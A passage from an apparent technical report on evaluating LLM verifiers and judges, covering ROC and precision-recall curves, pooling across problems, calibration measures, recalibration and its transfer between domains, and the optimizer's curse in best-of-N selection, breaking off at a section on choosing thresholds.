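| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.04 |

Straight lines join the points. A system can reach any point on a line by accepting some of the tied solutions at random. If it accepts every solution with two or more votes and a random quarter of those with exactly one vote, its false rejection rate is 5% and its false acceptance rate is about 38%.

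An uninformative score accepts the same share of both classes at every threshold, so its ROC curve is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The height of a point above that diagonal is Youden's index J. In the example, J is highest, at 0.68, when three votes are enough to accept.

### What the slopes and the area mean

The slope of a segment is the share of correct solutions that receive a given number of accept votes, divided by the share of incorrect solutions that receive the same number. Of the correct solutions, 60% receive five accept votes, compared with 5% of the incorrect ones, so a unanimous accept is 12 times as likely for a correct solution. Multiplying this ratio by the odds that a solution is correct before the vote gives the odds after it. If 20% of solutions are correct, the odds are 0.25 before the vote and 3 after a unanimous accept, which is a 75% chance of being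 correct.

Exactly four votes raise the odds that a solution is correct only to 0.64, a 39% chance, so solutions with four votes are more often wrong than right. Requiring at least four votes still gives a precision of 61.9% because it also accepts the unanimous solutions, which are correct more often.

The slope of an ROC curve should fall from left to right. If a segment is steeper than the one before it, its solutions are correct more often than those in the previous segment, despite having lower scores. Either the score ranks solutions wrongly there or the labelled set is too small to tell.

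The area under the example's curve, the usual measure of discrimination, is 0.905. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes this area as the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The correct solution has more votes in 138,752 of them, the two tie in 12,160, and the incorrect solution has more in 9,088. Adding half the ties to the first number and dividing by 160,000 gives 0.905. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether or not they are good estimates of probability.

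### Precision-recall curves and the base rate

The ROC curve leaves out the base rate. A precision-recall curve includes it, by plotting precision against recall, the share of correct solutions accepted. These are the points for the example verifier at three base rates:

| Accept votes needed | Recall | Precision, 60% correct | Precision, 20% correct | Precision, 2% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
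| 5 | 60% | 94.7% | 75.0% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 78% | 90.7% | 61.9% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 86.8% | 52.4% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 94% | 81.5% | 42.3% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 98% | 72.8% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |

All three columns come from the same ROC curve. The bottom row is the base rate, which is also the precision of accepting solutions at random. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the base rate. For unanimous acceptance, the gain is 55 percentage points at a 20% base rate, 35 at 60% and 18 at 2%.

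The ROC curve stays the same only if the two error rates do. If the base rate falls because the problems have become harder, the false rejection rate will probably rise, and both the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve will change.

Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve in one number. It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there and adds up the results. Average precision depends on the base rate, and for the example verifier it is 0.153 at a 2% base rate, 0.656 at 20% and 0.909 at 60%. It also depends on which class counts as positive. With "flawed" as the positive class, the same votes at the same 20% base rate have an average precision of 0.964. The area under the ROC curve is 0.905 in all four cases.

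Gulati and Wunder tested three open models that solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers by the renormalised probability of "Yes". They report ROC area and average precision, with errors as the positive class. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same ROC area on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (0.697) as on the harder MATH problems (0.696). Its average precision was much higher on MATH (0.673) than on GSM8K (0.350), mainly because errors made up 49.4% of its answers on MATH and only 17.8% on GSM8K. A reader who saw only the average precision would think the model was much better at finding errors on MATH.

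The same effect can make a good benchmark result useless in practice. In citation tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 91.6% of the fabricated references and 16.1% of the valid ones. A little over half of the references were fabricated, so about 87% of its flags were correct. If one reference in 100 were fabricated, only about 5% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

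### Why a larger area can mean a worse verifier

The area covers every threshold, but a system uses only one. Suppose that a second verifier sorts the same 1,000 solutions into three groups:

| Score | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 8 |
| Middle | 20 | 192 |
| Low | 40 | 600 |

The second verifier's ROC curve passes through (1%, 70%) and (25%, 80%), and the area under it is 0.859, less than the first verifier's 0.905. The curves cross at a false acceptance rate of about 10%, below which the second verifier is better and above which the first is.

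For a system that publishes accepted solutions without further review, the second verifier is much better. At its strictest threshold, it accepts 140 correct solutions and 8 flawed ones, a precision of 94.6%. The first verifier accepts 120 correct and 40 flawed solutions at its strictest threshold. If the false acceptance rate must be no higher than 1%, the first verifier can accept only a random fifth of the solutions that pass that threshold. It then keeps 12% of the correct solutions, while the second verifier keeps 70%.

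By contrast, the first verifier is better for a system that passes accepted solutions to an expert and must keep 88% of the correct ones. It does this by requiring three votes, and the expert receives 160 flawed solutions. The second verifier's top two groups contain only 80% of the correct solutions, so the system would also have to accept two fifths of the low group at random, and the expert would receive 440 flawed solutions. Choosing by area selects the first verifier for both jobs, even though the second verifier is much better for the earlier one.

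Real scores can also have similar areas under the curve but perform differently at a particular threshold. Gulati and Wunder compared the probability of "Yes" with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the judge's internal activations during the same judging pass. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the areas were 0.873 for the token probability and 0.858 for the probe, a difference within sampling error. They then considered a reviewer who could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, about 66 of 1,319. The reviewer would find 43 of the 107 wrong answers using the probe, compared with 33 using the token probability. The error rate among the unreviewed answers would be 5.1% with the probe and 5.9% with the token probability. The probe's advantage disappeared when the reviewer could check 20% of the answers.

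Gulati and Wunder also prove why the area can't show this. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, then

average share of errors found = e / 2 + (1 − e) × area

where the average runs over every review budget from 0% to 100%. A budget of 80% therefore counts as much as a budget of 5%, though few reviewers could check 80% of the answers.

A large difference in area may also have little practical effect. For Llama on MATH, the area was 0.865 for the probe and 0.696 for the token probability, the widest gap in the study. Yet reviewing 5% of the answers caught only 10.1% of the errors when the probe selected them, and 8.0% when the token probability did. About half of the answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of them can't catch more than about 10% of the errors, and the probe reached that limit.

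It is better to fix the error limit or review budget first, then compare verifiers at that point. This requires enough labelled solutions near the point, because the left end of an ROC curve often depends on very few. For instance, the second verifier's 1% false acceptance rate comes from eight flawed solutions.

### A single verdict is a single point

A bare verdict has only one operating point on the ROC plot. Connecting that point to the lower-left and upper-right corners with straight lines gives an area under the curve of (1 + J) / 2, which equals the verdict's balanced accuracy. For the example verifier, the area is 0.794 for a single verdict, 0.84 for the majority verdict of all five votes, and 0.905 for the vote share.

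The more serious problem is that the point may violate a limit that the system has to meet. Suppose the false rejection rate must not exceed 5%. A single verdict in the example has a false rejection rate of 16.4%. The system could meet the limit by randomly accepting about 70% of the solutions it rejects, but its false acceptance rate would then be 77%. The mixture of two vote-share thresholds described above meets the same limit with a false acceptance rate of 38%.

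Nie and colleagues met this problem in their tests with gpt-oss-120b. They gave a single verdict no credit if its average false rejection rate broke the limit, because the system would then have to pass every solution to the expert. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions rejected:

| Solutions | Limit on false rejection | One verdict | Threshold on 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 5% | 0% | 38.4% |
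| Putnam problems | 10% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Research problems | 5% | 0% | 35.9% |
| Research problems | 10% | 43.3% | 48.8% |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 54.4% | 69.2% |

On the research problems, relaxing the limit from 5% to 10% raises the single verdict's result from zero to nearly that of 16 votes, even though the verdicts are the same in both rows. The zeros mean that the verifier's one operating point was above the limit, not that its verdicts contain no information.

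Some verifiers also can't be compared using single points. On the citation benchmark, GPT-5.1 accepted 16.3% of the fabricated references and rejected 41.1% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both, accepting 8.4% and rejecting 16.1%, so it would be the better choice at any base rate and however the two kinds of error are weighted. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 52.4% of the fabricated references but rejected only 5.0% of the valid ones, so it is neither better nor worse than Claude in general. Without a usable score from Claude, we can't tell whether a more lenient threshold would let it match Gemini's false rejection rate while still rejecting more fabrications than Gemini does.

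### Pooling over problems

Most published curves pool solutions to many different problems. A verifier can then get a large area under the curve partly by giving higher scores to solutions to easy problems, because most of those solutions are correct.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a generator answers two questions ten times each. For the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The area under the ROC curve is 0.9 when the answers are pooled. It is only 0.5 for each question separately, because correct and incorrect answers to the same question get the same score.

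The general relationship, which *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) sets out, is

pooled area = λ × area within problems + (1 − λ) × area between problems

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. This share is usually tiny. If the labelled set contains only one solution per problem, it is zero, and the pooled area contains no comparisons between solutions to the same problem at all.

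*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analysed a verifier on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. The verifier reads a proposed bug fix, called a patch, without running it and outputs a probability of "yes". The data cover 492 issues with 22 patches each, so fewer than 1% of the correct–incorrect pairs concern the same issue. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 with all patches pooled and 0.75 within an issue. The verifier gave higher scores on easy issues, with a correlation of 0.59 between an issue's average score and the share of its patches that worked.

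The difference of 0.04 is modest, and an area of 0.75 still means that the verifier distinguishes good patches from bad ones. But a forecast of how often the highest-scoring of 16 patches would be correct was 5.3 percentage points too high when it ignored the difference and used pooled scores, compared with 2.4 points too high when it included a separate shift in scores for each issue.

Pooling can hide much more than this. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues measured how certain five reasoning models were of the tokens in their own answers to competition mathematics and science questions. The area is calculated the same way for a generator's certainty as for a verifier's score. With one of their measures, the average area was 0.799 when answers to different questions were pooled and 0.583 when only answers to the same question were compared. For Gemma 4 26B, the figures were 0.763 and 0.498, so despite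 a respectable pooled result, its certainty was no better than chance at picking the correct answer to a given question.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the order of two methods. The score in the two-question example has a pooled area of 0.9, so it would beat a score that ranks 80% of all pairs correctly both within and between questions, even though only the second score could help to choose an answer.

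Pooled error rates have a related bias. Zhou and colleagues found in *Variation in Verification* that false rejections are rarer on easy problems. Suppose that a verifier accepts 95% of the correct solutions to an easy problem and 50% of those to a hard one, and that the generator produces nine correct solutions to the easy problem and one to the hard problem. The pooled acceptance rate for correct solutions is 90.5%, even though the verifier rejects half of the correct solutions to the hard problem.

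When each problem has several solutions, the remedy is to compare only solutions to the same problem and average the results. When there is only one solution per problem, one can compare solutions to problems of equal difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this on nine benchmarks with four models. With difficulty held constant, the models' confidence, as stated in words, had an average area of 0.74. The paper's own confidence estimate led stated confidence by 0.05, down from 0.08, so part of its apparent advantage came from recognising difficulty.

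The area under the curve computed within each problem is the relevant measure for choosing among solutions to the same problem. A single threshold for all problems will produce the pooled error rates as long as the mix of easy and hard problems stays the same. If the verifier then receives only hard problems, its ability to recognise easy ones no longer improves its error rates.

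## How well confidence tracks correctness

An ROC curve measures discrimination, which is whether correct solutions tend to score higher than incorrect ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The curve therefore can't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the solution is correct, as a reader will probably assume. That depends on calibration, which is whether 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are correct.

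A verifier can have good discrimination or good calibration without having both. If it scores every correct solution 0.52 and every incorrect one 0.51, it discriminates perfectly, but its scores can't be read as probabilities. If it scores every solution 0.20 and 20% of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which tests 20 models' confidence, uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks the outcomes, which this report calls discrimination.

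### Confidence in the solution or in the verdict

Papers also differ in whether they measure the probability that the solution is correct or the probability that the verdict is right. The two are equal when the verifier accepts and add up to 1 when it rejects, but their averages over many solutions can be very different. In the table, the example's vote share serves as the probability that the solution is correct, and the size of the majority serves as the probability that the majority verdict is right.

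| Accept votes | Solutions | Vote share | Correct solutions | Size of majority | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 92 | 80% | 39.1% | 80% | 39.1% |
| 3 | 84 | 60% | 23.8% | 60% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 108 | 40% | 11.1% | 60% | 88.9% |
| 1 | 192 | 20% | 4.2% | 80% | 95.8% |
| 0 | 364 | 0% | 1.1% | 100% | 98.9% |

The share of votes accepting a solution greatly overstates the probability that the solution is correct, except when the share is zero. The same votes look well calibrated when the size of the majority is read as confidence in the verdict. Unanimous verdicts are right 91.6% of the time, 4–1 verdicts 77.5% and 3–2 verdicts 60.4%. But acceptances are badly overconfident and the 4–1 and 3–2 rejections are underconfident, so pooling them by the size of the majority cancels most of the error. Anyone who acts on acceptances needs the probability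 that the solution is correct, or at least separate figures for acceptances and rejections.

### Three measures and their weaknesses

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the cases into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct cases, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |average score in g − share correct in g|

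In the example, all 160 solutions with a score of 1 should be correct, but only 120 are, a gap of 40. The gaps in the other groups are 37.6, 30.4, 31.2, 30.4 and 4. All six gaps add up to 173.6 out of 1,000 solutions, so the ECE is 0.17. The ECE for confidence in the verdict is only 0.05.

Scores with many values must be grouped into bins to compute ECE, usually ten of equal width, and the result depends on the choice of bins. A useless score can also have a low ECE, as the constant score of 0.20 shows, and a useful score can have a high one. In the citation benchmark of Kim and colleagues, a tool that only checks whether a reference's digital identifier exists had an ECE of 0.082, although it caught just 21.8% of the fabricated references. The team's own rule-based checker caught 82.0% and wrongly flagged only 5.1% of valid references, but its ECE of 0.395 was the worst in the comparison.

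The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (s − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and reporting one's true probability gives the lowest expected score. The example verifier scores 0.14. Miscalibration accounts for about 0.05 of this, and the other 0.09 would remain even if every vote count were mapped to the right probability, because the votes don't completely separate correct from incorrect solutions. A constant 0.20 scores 0.16, so unlike the ECE, the Brier score isn't better for an uninformative verifier just because it is right on average. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination and depends on the base rate. If 2% of solutions are correct, a constant score of 0.02 gets a Brier score of about 0.02 without any information about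 individual solutions.

The Kuiper statistic needs no bins. It sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and score, each with a weight w:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ w_j × (y_j − s_j), with j from 1 to k

The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. The example gives 0.17 with equal weights and tied solutions kept together. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistic as its main measure but weights each difference by the score, so that errors at high confidence count most. That version gives 0.11 for the same data, so figures with different weights are not comparable. The constant score also gets a Kuiper statistic near zero if its cases come in random order.

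The measures can also rank methods differently. For one judge in that study, GPT-OSS 20B, a trained probe does better than repeated voting on the JudgeBench set by the Kuiper statistic (0.060 against 0.074) but worse by the ECE (0.126 against 0.100). It is safest to report the Brier score along with a measure of discrimination and a table like the one above.

### Stated confidence, repeated sampling and probes

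Radharapu and colleagues compared three ways of getting a judge's confidence in its verdict. They tested eight models, each of which wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. Three were general-purpose dense models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B), and three were versions of these trained specifically to judge. The other two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS 20B, were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

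For stated confidence, the judge gave a number from 0 to 100 after its verdict. For repeated sampling, it judged each pair ten times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The third method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's middle layers at the last token. Radharapu and colleagues fitted the weights to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 verdicts with known outcomes. The probe needs only one run of the judge but requires access to the model's internals.

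The training verdicts came from part of PPE, which has about 12,700 pairs that test correctness and 10,200 that record human preferences. The rest of PPE served as one test. The probes were also tested on new material from JudgeBench, which has 620 difficult pairs of one right and one wrong response, and RewardBench, which has about 3,000 mostly easier pairs. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges.

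| Judge and method | PPE correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B, ten votes | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Llama 70B, probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B, ten votes | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 32B, probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probe was much better on PPE and JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench. Voting made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident.

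The reversal on RewardBench reflects the test set more than the methods. The clearest example is the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to judge. It was right on 84.4% of RewardBench pairs, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, so its average confidence must have been about 84%. On JudgeBench it was right on 54.9% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and its ECE was 0.263. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence there was about 81%, only about 3 percentage points lower than on RewardBench, although its accuracy was almost 30 points lower. Its stated confidence looked well calibrated on RewardBench because the pairs were easy enough for its accuracy to match the confidence it would have stated anyway.

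The probe's probabilities, by contrast, were too low on RewardBench, because it had learned from verdicts that were less often right than those on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues point out that this kind of error is preferable where a wrong verdict has serious consequences, but it also sends correct verdicts to a reviewer who didn't need to see them.

The probe's advantage on JudgeBench is also narrower than the ECE suggests. The chance that a right verdict got a higher confidence than a wrong one ranged across judges from 0.52 to 0.71 with the probe and from 0.47 to 0.69 with stated confidence. For five of the seven judges compared this way, the probe led by 0.02 or less. So it mostly corrected the general level of confidence and barely improved the ranking. The probe learned that level from 4,000 labelled verdicts, while the stated confidences were not adjusted. Adjusting them with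 the same labels might well have closed much of the gap.

### Other judges and newer models

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own answers were correct and, according to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), used the probability of "True" as the confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and related work as showing that models can express calibrated confidence with suitable prompts. It also cites a 2024 finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that makes models helpful in conversation, distorts their internal probabilities.

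Later evidence is mixed on whether confidence tracks correctness and whether post-training ruins that link. *Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that rewording a model's least confident answers to sound unsure helped little, because models are often confident in wrong answers. Further training did not consistently harm calibration in the judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested. On PPE correctness, training to judge lowered the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 70B from 0.131 to 0.074, raised it for Llama 8B from 0.174 to 0.213, and left it almost unchanged for Qwen 32B.

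*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, on 350 JudgeBench pairs. Nearly all were overconfident. When the judges stated their confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B, which was right on 77% of pairs, to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20%. Measuring confidence in other ways helped some of the weaker judges but not others. Mistral-Nemo's ECE fell to 0.69 with ten votes and 0.65 with normalised token probabilities, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.39 to 0.47 and 0.45 respectively. Judges with similar accuracy also differed in calibration, with ECEs of 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 (64% accurate) and 0.26 for GPT-4.1 (63%).

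An accuracy of 20% on a choice between two responses is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably counts something besides a wrong choice as an error, such as a tie or a verdict that changes with the order of the responses. If so, part of the measured overconfidence comes from the scoring rule.

Newer models show similar results. The ECEs in the table come from Kim and colleagues' citation benchmark, and the accuracies are calculated from the error rates they report.

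| Verifier | Right verdicts | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 0.316 |

If these verifiers were overconfident throughout, each one's average confidence was between about 91% and 99%, while accuracy varied by 25 points across them. As on RewardBench, the best-calibrated verifiers are those whose accuracy comes closest to a confidence level that is high for all of them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across tasks in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of commercial models. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

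ConfidenceBench tested how confident 15 models were in their own answers to 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a certain place on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, did worst, at 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Part of each difference reflects how many questions the model got right, because Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration. The scores also don't measure how well the models would judge somebody else's solutions.

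### Recalibrating a score

A function fitted on labelled solutions can repair a miscalibrated score by turning it into a probability. Afrin and Shihab (2026) test the usual functions in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Two of them use the log-odds of the score s, log(s / (1 − s)).

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a constant T, so a T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Fitting this one parameter takes few labels, but a score above 0.5 always stays above 0.5. In the example, no value of T can turn a vote share of 60% into the required 24%.

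Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a constant a and adds a constant b. Adding b can move all scores up or down, so this method can correct a verifier that accepts too readily.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability that the solution is correct. It groups solutions by score, replaces each score with the observed share of correct solutions in its group, and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring one has a smaller share. It can fit any rising curve, but with few labels it also fits the noise.

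Log-odds are infinite for a vote share of 0 or 1. For votes it is simpler to fit the log-odds of being correct directly to the number of accept votes v, by logistic regression. On the example this gives

log-odds = 1.062 × v − 4.365

The table compares the result with isotonic regression. In this data the observed shares rise with every vote, so isotonic regression returns them unchanged.

| Accept votes | Vote share | Isotonic | Platt | Base rate 60% | Base rate 2% |
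|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 94.7% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 39.1% | 47.1% | 79.4% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 23.8% | 23.5% | 65.2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 42.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 20.7% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

Platt scaling reduces the ECE from 0.17 to 0.016 and the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.09. Isotonic regression reduces the ECE to zero, but only because it was measured on the same solutions used for fitting. A fair estimate would require labels that were not used for fitting.

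The last two columns adjust the isotonic probabilities to a new base rate. If p_old is the base rate in the labelled set and p_new the one in use, then

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) − log(p_old / (1 − p_old))

If the share of correct solutions falls from 20% to 2%, the odds that any given solution is correct are multiplied by 0.082. For a unanimously accepted solution, the odds fall from 3 to 0.245, which lowers the probability that it is correct from 75% to 19.7%. This adjustment is exact if the distribution of the verifier's votes stays the same for correct solutions and for incorrect ones.

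The column for a 60% base rate also shows, on a small scale, how the RewardBench result arises. Its probabilities are almost equal to the raw vote shares, so the uncorrected votes would have an ECE of only 0.04 at that base rate, compared with 0.24 at 2%. The verifier and its error rates are the same at all three base rates, so a report that a verifier "is well calibrated" means little without the base rate.

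### What recalibration can't change

Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function keeps the solutions in the same order, so every threshold on the old score has a matching threshold on the new one that accepts the same solutions. In the example, accepting at a recalibrated probability of 20% or more is the same rule as requiring three votes. The ROC curve and the area under it therefore stay the same. Such recalibration makes a score easier to interpret but doesn't improve the trade between false acceptances and false rejections.

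No increasing function can therefore correct a score that ranks solutions wrongly, such as the verdict probabilities that Qi and colleagues found were higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Isotonic regression can make the curve slightly worse, because merging groups creates ties. Using a separate function for each type of problem, however, can reorder solutions to problems of different types, which can make the pooled curve better or worse.

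Recalibrating scores can change which solutions a fixed threshold accepts. Suppose a system accepts at a score of 0.5 or more. With raw vote shares, it accepts the 336 solutions with at least three votes. After Platt scaling, it accepts only the 160 with five votes, and the false rejection rate rises from 12% to 40%. Afrin and Shihab observed this effect with a threshold of 0.5 and a fixed cost for each case not accepted. Platt scaling fitted on other domains cut the share of accepted cases from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost from 0.507 to 0.728.

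### Using a recalibration in another domain

Because labels are expensive, the function can be fitted on a domain with an answer key and then used on one without. Afrin and Shihab tested this kind of transfer with 13 judges and eight domains, including grade-school mathematics, code, summaries and questions about common misconceptions. Twelve judges were open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge stated a probability that a small model's answer was correct. They fitted the functions on 24 answers from one domain and tested them on 24 from another. Including a second set of answers from a different generator, they tested 1,176 transfers.

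These are the results for the main group of eight judges. A negative change is an improvement, and harm means that the Brier score in the new domain was worse than with raw scores.

| Method | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Transfers with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
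| Temperature scaling | All other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers in the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred better than Platt scaling, probably because the constant that Platt scaling adds depends on the base rate of the domain it was fitted on. Calibrating with sixteen labels from the new domain worked slightly better than everything learned from other domains, and did harm about half as often.

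The small judges' raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. The best recalibration methods improved on this by about 0.16, roughly the same gain as answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. For these judges, recalibration mostly removed unfounded confidence, and the recalibrated scores carried little information about correctness.

A calibration function borrowed from another domain can make a judge's probabilities worse, and the harm may be greater for better judges. Among four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowed Platt scaling raised the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317 (lower is better) and did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling on 16 labels from the target domain lowered it to 0.180 and never did harm. The Claude result covers one model and 56 transfers, and Afrin and Shihab call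 the trend suggestive, but it makes sense that a correction meant for other material would do more harm to probabilities that were already decent.

Attempts to do without local labels mostly failed. One method estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores and applies the log-odds adjustment. It worked on artificial data where only the base rate had changed, but on the real transfers it raised the Brier score by 0.023 and did harm in 49% of cases. Real domains also differ in how judges score correct and incorrect answers. Another method gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new domain. It had no effect because questions from different domains shared too little vocabulary for any labelled ones to resemble the new ones.

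The difference in the judged answers' accuracy between the two domains didn't reliably predict harm either. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and 0.09 with the second generator. Two domains can have equal accuracy but opposite relationships between score and correctness. In a constructed example by Afrin and Shihab, half of the answers in each domain score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and 50% of the answers in each domain are correct. In the first domain, each score equals the fraction of answers with that score that are correct. In the second, 75% of the answers scoring 0.25 are correct, compared with 25% of those scoring 0.75.

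### Why the best of many scores is too high

Keeping only the highest-scoring of several solutions also tends to select a score that is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general effect in *The optimizer's curse*. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. In their example, quoted on a topic page called *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, but the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

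*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that test several changes to a model and keep the best. If a share h² of the variance in measured gains is real and the rest is noise, the winner's measured gain is too high by

(1 − h²) × (average lead of the winner over the mean candidate)

plus any error that all candidates share. If half the variance is noise, half of the winner's lead is an illusion. More candidates mean a larger lead and therefore a larger overestimate.

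When a verifier's scores are calibrated on a pool of different problems, a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the solutions with that score are correct across the pool, but the share can differ from problem to problem. Suppose that a generator solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and that on both problems the verifier gives a high score to 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. With equally many attempts at each problem, 80% of the high-scoring solutions are correct, so the calibrated value for a high score is 0.8. Yet about 97% of the high-scoring solutions to the easy problem are correct, compared with about 31% for the hard one.

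If the system instead draws 16 solutions to each problem and keeps one with the highest score, both problems will almost certainly yield a high-scoring solution. That solution is correct 97% of the time on the easy problem and 31% on the hard one, an average of 64%, so the score of 0.8 that was calibrated without selection is now 16 points too high. Without selection, 26% of high scores came from the hard problem. Selection raises that share to half, because each problem now supplies one solution regardless of how many of its attempts scored high.

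The effect on real verifiers varies. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems from MATH. For a probe that scores each solution separately, increasing the number of solutions from 4 to 64 raised the share of problems with a correct chosen answer from 72.0% to 74.3%, but the Brier score of the probe's confidence in those answers got worse by 27%. The Brier score did not worsen for a larger verifier with 7 billion parameters. It also held steady on MATH for the study's own method, which reads all the solutions together before scoring any of them, but it got worse on another competition, AMC12. Reading all the solutions together should help because, as in the two-problem example, widely differing answers are a sign that the problem is hard.

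A threshold's error rates may not hold in use, because they are measured on ordinary solutions and the system applies the threshold to selected ones. Balaji (2026) tested this in *Certified by Abstention* with two small models and two kinds of score, the model's own token probabilities and a probe. Balaji set thresholds on ordinary solutions to keep the error rate among accepted ones below a target, then applied them to the best of up to 32 solutions. The error rate exceeded the target in three of the four combinations of model and score, and in the worst case it rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. In the fourth, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it stayed at about 0.7 times the target. These figures are rough because they come from the minority of trials in which the procedure accepted anything.

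None of this affects the choice among candidates, which, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) notes, depends on their order within one problem and not on absolute calibration. It does matter when the system reports the winner's score as a probability or compares it with a threshold. The remedy is to run the same selection on the labelled problems, with the same number of candidates, and fit the recalibration only on the winners. In the two-problem example, this would correctly change a high score to 0.64.

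## Choosing the threshold for the job

Whether to accept a solution with a 64% chance of being correct depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which we can't learn by measuring the verifier. Accepting a faulty bug fix does a lot of harm if the fix goes straight to customers, and rejecting a correct proof of an open problem throws away an important result.

### The cost rule

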